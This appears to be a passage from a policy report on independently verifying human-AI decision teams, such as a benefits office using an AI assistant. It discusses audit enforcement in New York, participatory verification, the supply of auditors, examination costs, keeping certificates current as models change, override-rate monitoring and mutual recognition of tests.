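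In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company. Their review was similar to a back-check in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator. The result suggests that a public body adds little by reading reports unless it has staff who know what to look for.

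Complaints added even less, with the department receiving two in two years. When the comptroller's investigators made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, staff sent only three to the right place. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. They are least likely to find out when an employer ignores its duty to tell them, so relying on complaints works worst against the employers who most need investigating.

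The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which had gained money and staff under a new commissioner. Better enforcement should expose more missing or faulty audits. But unless the city changes the definition, employers could still argue that the law doesn't cover them because a recruiter makes the decision. The city has at least been hearing from workers, including union leaders and whistleblowers who testified at a hearing on AI in autumn 2026, according to WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence 'Threatens' Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026).

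### The argument for participatory verification

Some researchers would involve affected people in the verification itself. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system meets a precise specification. Such a proof can be correct and still leave out what people care about, such as whether they can understand or challenge a decision. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) calls the result "certification theatre" and proposes *participatory verification* instead.

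Affected people would first discuss their priorities in workshops. Specialists would turn these into precise requirements, and the participants would check that nothing had been lost. Once the verifier had tested the system, the participants would help interpret the results. For the benefits office, claimants might ask that every refusal give a reason they can understand. A specialist might write this as "every refusal cites the relevant rule", and a claimant could point out that a rule number doesn't explain why the claim was refused.

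Salehi Fathabadi also wants to verify whether trust changes when it should. In simplified form, one requirement is

G(*evidence* → F *adjustment*)

Here G means "at all times" and F means "at some later time", so the formula means that whenever people get new evidence about a system, they must eventually adjust how much they trust it. This is a good way to think about over-reliance, because caseworkers should check more closely after a run of bad recommendations. But the formula has no deadline, so a caseworker who became more careful two years later would satisfy it. A verifier would need a deadline such as "within the next 50 claims".

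Another part of the proposal divides responsibility for an outcome into shares that add up to 1. If a wrong refusal began with a bad recommendation that a hurried caseworker accepted, the developer might get 0.5, the caseworker 0.2 and the manager who set the workload 0.3. This would at least recognise the manager's role. However, the shares depend on a model of what caused the error, and because their total is fixed, a developer would have an incentive to name more contributors to reduce its own share.

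Nobody has tried the full method. Salehi Fathabadi illustrates it with self-driving vehicles at a junction to show what the notation can express, but includes no data from real participants.

### Time, money and access

The usual objection is that affected people can't do this work because they have jobs and children, can't pay experts to advise them, and can't see the evidence.

Money is the easiest of these to deal with. Paying four claimants $30 an hour for three hours each a week, over a 20-week verification, would cost $7,200, or 12% of a $60,000 examination. That is affordable, but someone has to fund it, perhaps through a pooled fund. Without payment, the panel would probably consist of people who can afford to volunteer and include few who are waiting for housing benefit.

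Access is harder because claimants have no right to read their neighbours' files. They could instead ask the verifier to answer questions from the files, such as how long people waited for an appeal. They would have to trust the answers, although a back-checker could recheck some.

A small panel also can't represent everyone. If a tenth of claimants have recently moved house, a random panel of eight has a 43% chance of including none of them. Salehi Fathabadi accepts that a few representatives may have to speak for millions of users with conflicting values. He is considering representative sampling and grouping people by their values, but notes that these raise fairness problems too. A panel is more useful for deciding which problems to count than for measuring how common they are, which a random sample of files does better.

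Many people may be happy to leave much of the work to specialists. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Fathom survey in which 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop safeguards for AI, and a separate survey whose respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Neither result rules out a role for users, since an expert in statistics may know nothing about claiming housing benefit.

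### Which roles have evidence behind them

The best evidence supports having real users take part in tests. In the British study of medical chatbots, real users did far worse than the models alone. Simulated patients failed to predict this, and a committee could not have worked it out by discussion. Who takes part also matters, because a benefits assistant that works well for a caseworker with a large monitor may be close to unusable for one who relies on a screen reader. Kalkar and colleagues point to a framework by Waters that would put disabled people and accessibility experts on the teams that try to break a system, and would test the system in homes and workplaces.

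Some evidence, such as that from complaints about US nursing homes, supports using incident reports to decide where to look. But New York's two complaints in two years would have been a very poor estimate of how many employers had broken the law. The benefits office should tell every claimant when AI has contributed to a refusal and how to report a problem, and should let caseworkers report faults without going through their managers. Verifiers should still estimate error rates from random samples.

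There is less evidence on what these groups add when they help set the criteria. Euro NCAP, whose members include consumer groups and insurers, chose a formula that limits the credit for automation, and carmakers might well have preferred an average. In New York, where users could comment but had no vote, the final definition left employers a large loophole. This fits the idea that groups have more influence as members of the deciding body than as consultees, but the two cases differ in many other ways, and governments and insurers might have chosen Euro NCAP's formula without any consumer groups. No test can settle how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval, so there is also a reason in principle to involve claimants in setting criteria.

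None of the five schemes lets users vote on whether a particular product or workplace passes, so they provide no evidence that such votes improve certificates. They probably wouldn't. If 5% of refusals were wrong, a vote wouldn't change that, and a claimants' representative who had voted for the certificate would find it harder to criticise the office later. The Accord didn't put its engineers' findings to a vote, but it gave unions real power over what happened next. A benefits scheme could do the same by having the verifier alone measure the error rate and letting claimants' and workers' representatives take the office to arbitration if it failed to correct the errors.

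## Are there enough verifiers, and can they keep up?

A city that wants an outsider to measure its benefits office's error rate has plenty of willing firms to choose from, but no reliable way to tell which are competent. Britain has 524 firms selling AI assurance, the local term for testing or auditing AI and reporting how far people can trust it, and 84 of them specialise in it, according to ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025). Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law on large developers requires an audit while describing "a profession that does not exist".

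Illinois can probably find enough auditors, because its law covers only a few very large companies and the audits start in 2028. A country that had to verify the human-AI teams in a thousand benefits offices would find this harder.

### Who is qualified?

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing or evaluating AI, writing standards or training auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They didn't agree on how to apply these or how much of each an evaluator needs. Because few people are expert in all three, the interviewees preferred a team of specialists to a generalist, but small firms may struggle to employ such a team. The interviewees also didn't agree on who should certify evaluators, and many suggested their own organisation.

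Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. By the same reasoning, a team that audits the benefits office needs someone who has decided housing claims. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a claim from a tenant whom the population register lists at another address, and the caseworker agrees. A data scientist would see only matching conclusions, but a former caseworker would know that the register can be a month out of date and would ask when the tenant moved.

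Private organisations such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already certify AI auditors, each by its own criteria. Kalkar and colleagues want an accredited body to certify them, and would let a verifier keep its designation only while its staff's certificates were current. Evaluators would have to renew their certificates, much as some privacy professionals do every two years.

They would also have evaluators take proficiency tests, which use cases with known answers. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, already sets rules for organisations that run such tests. In the benefits office, a tester could hide 20 files with known answers among the 500 refusals that the verifier rechecks, then count how many of those 20 the evaluator gets right.

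Hidden tests seem more useful than certificates, because they measure the work itself. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" and that it is hard to know which ones imply any ability. Experienced evaluators may not bother to get one, so a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is a beginner.

A competent evaluator also needs a method that works. To validate the planted-error test, researchers could plant bad recommendations in several offices, have experts recheck ordinary decisions from the same weeks, and compare the shares of planted and natural errors that caseworkers caught. Such evidence is scarce. An Ada Lovelace Institute report found limited evidence that current ways of checking AI in the British public sector work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI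 governance* (2026).

### Building the profession

In September 2025, Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT, set out a plan to create the missing profession in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The department promised a skills framework, work on what information verifiers need, a consortium to develop the profession, and an innovation fund, which PwC's *Building trust in AI* puts at £11 million.

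A year later the consortium existed, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* explains that its plans include a voluntary code of ethics and the skills framework. These are sensible first steps, but neither would test whether an evaluator is competent. Certification or registration of evaluators would come later.

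According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the roadmap also found that existing British certificates for AI assurance lacked accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS is developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems. That would help a city find someone to check its procedures, but not someone to test its caseworkers.

Many EU countries have been slow even to set up the authorities that designate notified bodies. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had named both a designating authority and a market regulator (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies (European Commission, *Article 35*), but an official total is hard to find.

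Team-NB, which represents Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation under the AI Act may not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the rules apply in August 2028. The association warned in 2025 that a shortage of reviewers could hinder the Act (Taylor 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would benefit from easier designation, but the schedule does look tight. BSI (2026), itself a certifier, supports a single application covering both the AI Act and medical device law, which could help.

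Medical device certification also suggests that the supply of verifiers follows demand. The number of certificates under the EU's newer device laws rose from 2,780 in 2022 to 5,627 in 2023. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that notified bodies have more recently cut staff because they had less work. Verifiers seem able to expand when a law creates steady work, but they won't pay staff to wait for it. This is a problem for voluntary schemes such as California's, which ask firms to build expertise before they have customers.

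Regulators need evaluators too. The EU's evaluation unit for AI models had 36 staff when it gained enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Those staff examine models, so hiring more of them would not add anyone who tests benefits offices.

### The price of examining one office

Published prices are scarce and cover very different jobs. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in AI credits, and British reviews of financial firms cost £2.5 million on average. None of these figures covers a test of people and software working together in an office.

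The estimate below therefore uses assumptions instead of market prices. It assumes a benefits expert costs $75 an hour, an evaluation specialist costs $150 an hour, and an expert takes 20 minutes to review a file.

| Task | Who does it | Hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the evaluation boundary, test plan and access | Evaluation specialist | 40 | $6,000 |
| Recheck 500 refusals, two experts per file | Benefits experts | 333 | $25,000 |
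| Recheck 200 overturned recommendations, two experts per file | Benefits experts | 133 | $10,000 |
| Write 200 fictitious claims with bad recommendations | Benefits experts | 67 | $5,000 |
| Interview caseworkers, managers and claimants | Evaluation specialist | 30 | $4,500 |
| Analyse the results and write the report | Evaluation specialist | 60 | $9,000 |
| **Total** | | **663** | **$59,500** |

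The total excludes travel, insurance and the office's own staff time. It depends heavily on how long each file takes to recheck, because rechecking accounts for almost 60% of the cost. At 40 minutes per file, the total would rise to $94,500.

Benefits experts would do about 80% of the work. If one person works 1,600 hours a year, examining a thousand offices annually would take about 330 benefits experts and 80 evaluation specialists. Kalkar and colleagues describe a different shortage for frontier developers, where the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. For benefits offices, verifiers could recruit former caseworkers and appeals officers, as long as none had recently worked for the office being examined.

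If a wrong refusal costs a claimant $4,000, as in the insurance example, preventing 15 would save claimants $60,000, slightly more than the $59,500 price of the examination. But the city would pay for both the examination and the extra benefits, while most of the gain would go to claimants, so cities may not volunteer.

### A six-month certificate for a two-month model

Leading developers replace their models about every two months. Suppose a verifier starts testing version 1 on the day of its release and issues a certificate six months later, on the day version 4 comes out. If the office installs every new version immediately, it will have stopped using version 1 four months before the certificate is issued. If it keeps version 1 until a one-year certificate expires, it will end up nine versions behind.

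If a new version arrives every *r* months and testing takes *t* months, the certificate covers the newest version for *r* − *t* months out of every *r*. If *t* is at least *r*, the certificate never covers the newest version. Cutting the test to two weeks would raise coverage to about three-quarters of the time.

A benefits office doesn't need every new model, and its purchase contract could require the vendor to keep the same version for a year. That would slow the problem down, but developers eventually retire old models, and the office's staff and workload could still change.

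### Keeping a certificate current

Certifiers and regulators already use several remedies for outdated findings, but mostly for products and procedures. None of the uses in the table's middle column involves certifying a human-AI team.

| Remedy | In use | Proposed or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Three years for management-system certificates; yearly audits of New York hiring tools | A limit of four or five years on notified bodies' certificates under the EU AI Act |
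| Retest after a defined change | New review of US medical devices after significant changes | Connecticut's pilot; the EU AI Act's rule on substantial modifications |
| Change plan agreed in advance | US medical devices that use AI | A similar EU rule for high-risk systems that keep learning |
| Continuous monitoring | Some hospitals' local checks of AI tools | Certificates that depend on a team's current override and error rates |
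| AI-assisted evaluation | AI agents in METR's inquiry; some work by notified bodies | An agreed way to check the AI's findings |

An expiry date is the easiest remedy to run, but a one-year certificate could stay valid through six new models, or force an unchanged office to pay for an unnecessary test. Requiring a retest after specified changes avoids both problems, provided the list includes changes in the workplace. For the benefits office, these might include a new model version, a workload above 30 claims a day, the replacement of a quarter of the caseworkers, or a new rule requiring a supervisor's consent to overturn a recommendation. An expiry date would still be useful for changes that nobody thought to list.

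Retesting everything after each trigger would be expensive, at $357,000 a year for six full examinations. US medical device law offers a cheaper model. Since 2022 it has let device makers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

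The benefits office could agree on a similar plan with its verifier. Before installing a new model, the developer would run it on 2,000 old claims, and the office would reject the model if its accuracy was below 95%. The verifier would then plant 200 bad recommendations during the first two weeks of use. If caseworkers caught fewer than half of them, the office would return to the old version. At the rates assumed above, this short retest would cost about $8,000, with $5,000 for the fictitious claims and $3,000 for 20 hours of a specialist's time. One full examination and five short retests a year would cost about $100,000.

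The second step is essential because a more accurate model can make caseworkers less careful. With 200 planted errors, the measured catch rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The retest would probably detect a fall from 60% to 45%, but could easily miss a fall to 55%. The verifier should therefore combine the results of several retests to look for a slow decline.

### Watching the override rate

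Monitoring can cover the weeks between tests. In the earlier example of an assistant that is right on 90% of claims, caseworkers overturn 7.5% of all recommendations. If that overturn rate dropped to 6.25%, an office with 5,000 claims a week would notice quickly, because chance alone would rarely move the weekly rate by more than about one percentage point.

But the override rate could drop whether the team has become more or less accurate. If a new model is right on 95% of claims and caseworkers behave as before, the override rate falls to 6.25% and the team's accuracy rises from 88.5% to 91.75%. If the model hasn't changed but caseworkers catch only 17.5% of its bad recommendations instead of 30%, the override rate also falls to 6.25%, but accuracy drops to 87.25%.

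To tell these apart, someone has to recheck decisions. The office already reviews 50 randomly chosen decisions a week, or 650 a quarter, which is enough to distinguish an error rate of 8.25% from one of 12.75%. An outside verifier should recheck some of these reviews, because the office has an interest in finding few errors. The override rate can provide a warning within a week, but the office may need another three months, or a larger emergency sample, to interpret it.

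### Letting AI do some of the checking

Using AI to read the files could bring the biggest saving. According to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, notified bodies are already using AI, and a panel discussed this at a November 2026 conference. METR's inquiry at OpenAI also relied on AI agents, though they were often unreliable.

Imagine that 170 of the office's 5,000 yearly refusals are wrong, or 3.4%, which is above the 3% limit. An AI checker reads them all and flags 400, including 136 of the wrong ones. If experts read only the flagged files, they will report an error rate of 2.7%, and the office will pass when it should fail.

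The experts must therefore also read a random sample of the files that the checker didn't flag. If they read 600 of those, they would read 1,000 files in total and could estimate the error rate about as precisely as if they had read 2,100 files chosen at random. The checker would save them roughly half the work, even though it missed a fifth of the errors. It would save less if it missed more, so the verifier should avoid basing the checker on the same underlying model as the claims assistant. The verifier should also repeat the random sample whenever it updates the checker.

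### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts a check that another has approved, could also save work. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already have a joint programme in which one audit of a medical device maker's quality management can serve all five regulators. The EU AI Act would let a body from outside the EU act as a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU.

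Mutual recognition of AI auditors' credentials is still only an idea. Groves and colleagues suggest that jurisdictions could recognise one another's certified auditors, who then wouldn't need a separate certificate for each market. They leave open whether a credential for checking compliance with Colorado's AI law could also count in the EU.

Recognition would help software vendors more than benefits offices. A vendor that sells the same assistant in ten states could have one set of model tests accepted in all ten. An office in a second state could reuse the test method, and perhaps the fictitious claims if the benefits rules were the same. But the verifier would still have to recheck that office's own files, which accounts for $35,000 of the $59,500 cost.

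Recognition can also spread a bad decision. Foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX before the crashes. If every state accepted every other state's verifiers, companies could choose a verifier from the most lenient state.

Proficiency tests could guard against this. For food benefits, where the main rules are federal, participating states could mix the same 100 files with known answers into all their verifiers' ordinary work each year. A state could then stop accepting findings from any verifier that missed too many errors, even if the verifier's home state still allowed it to practise.
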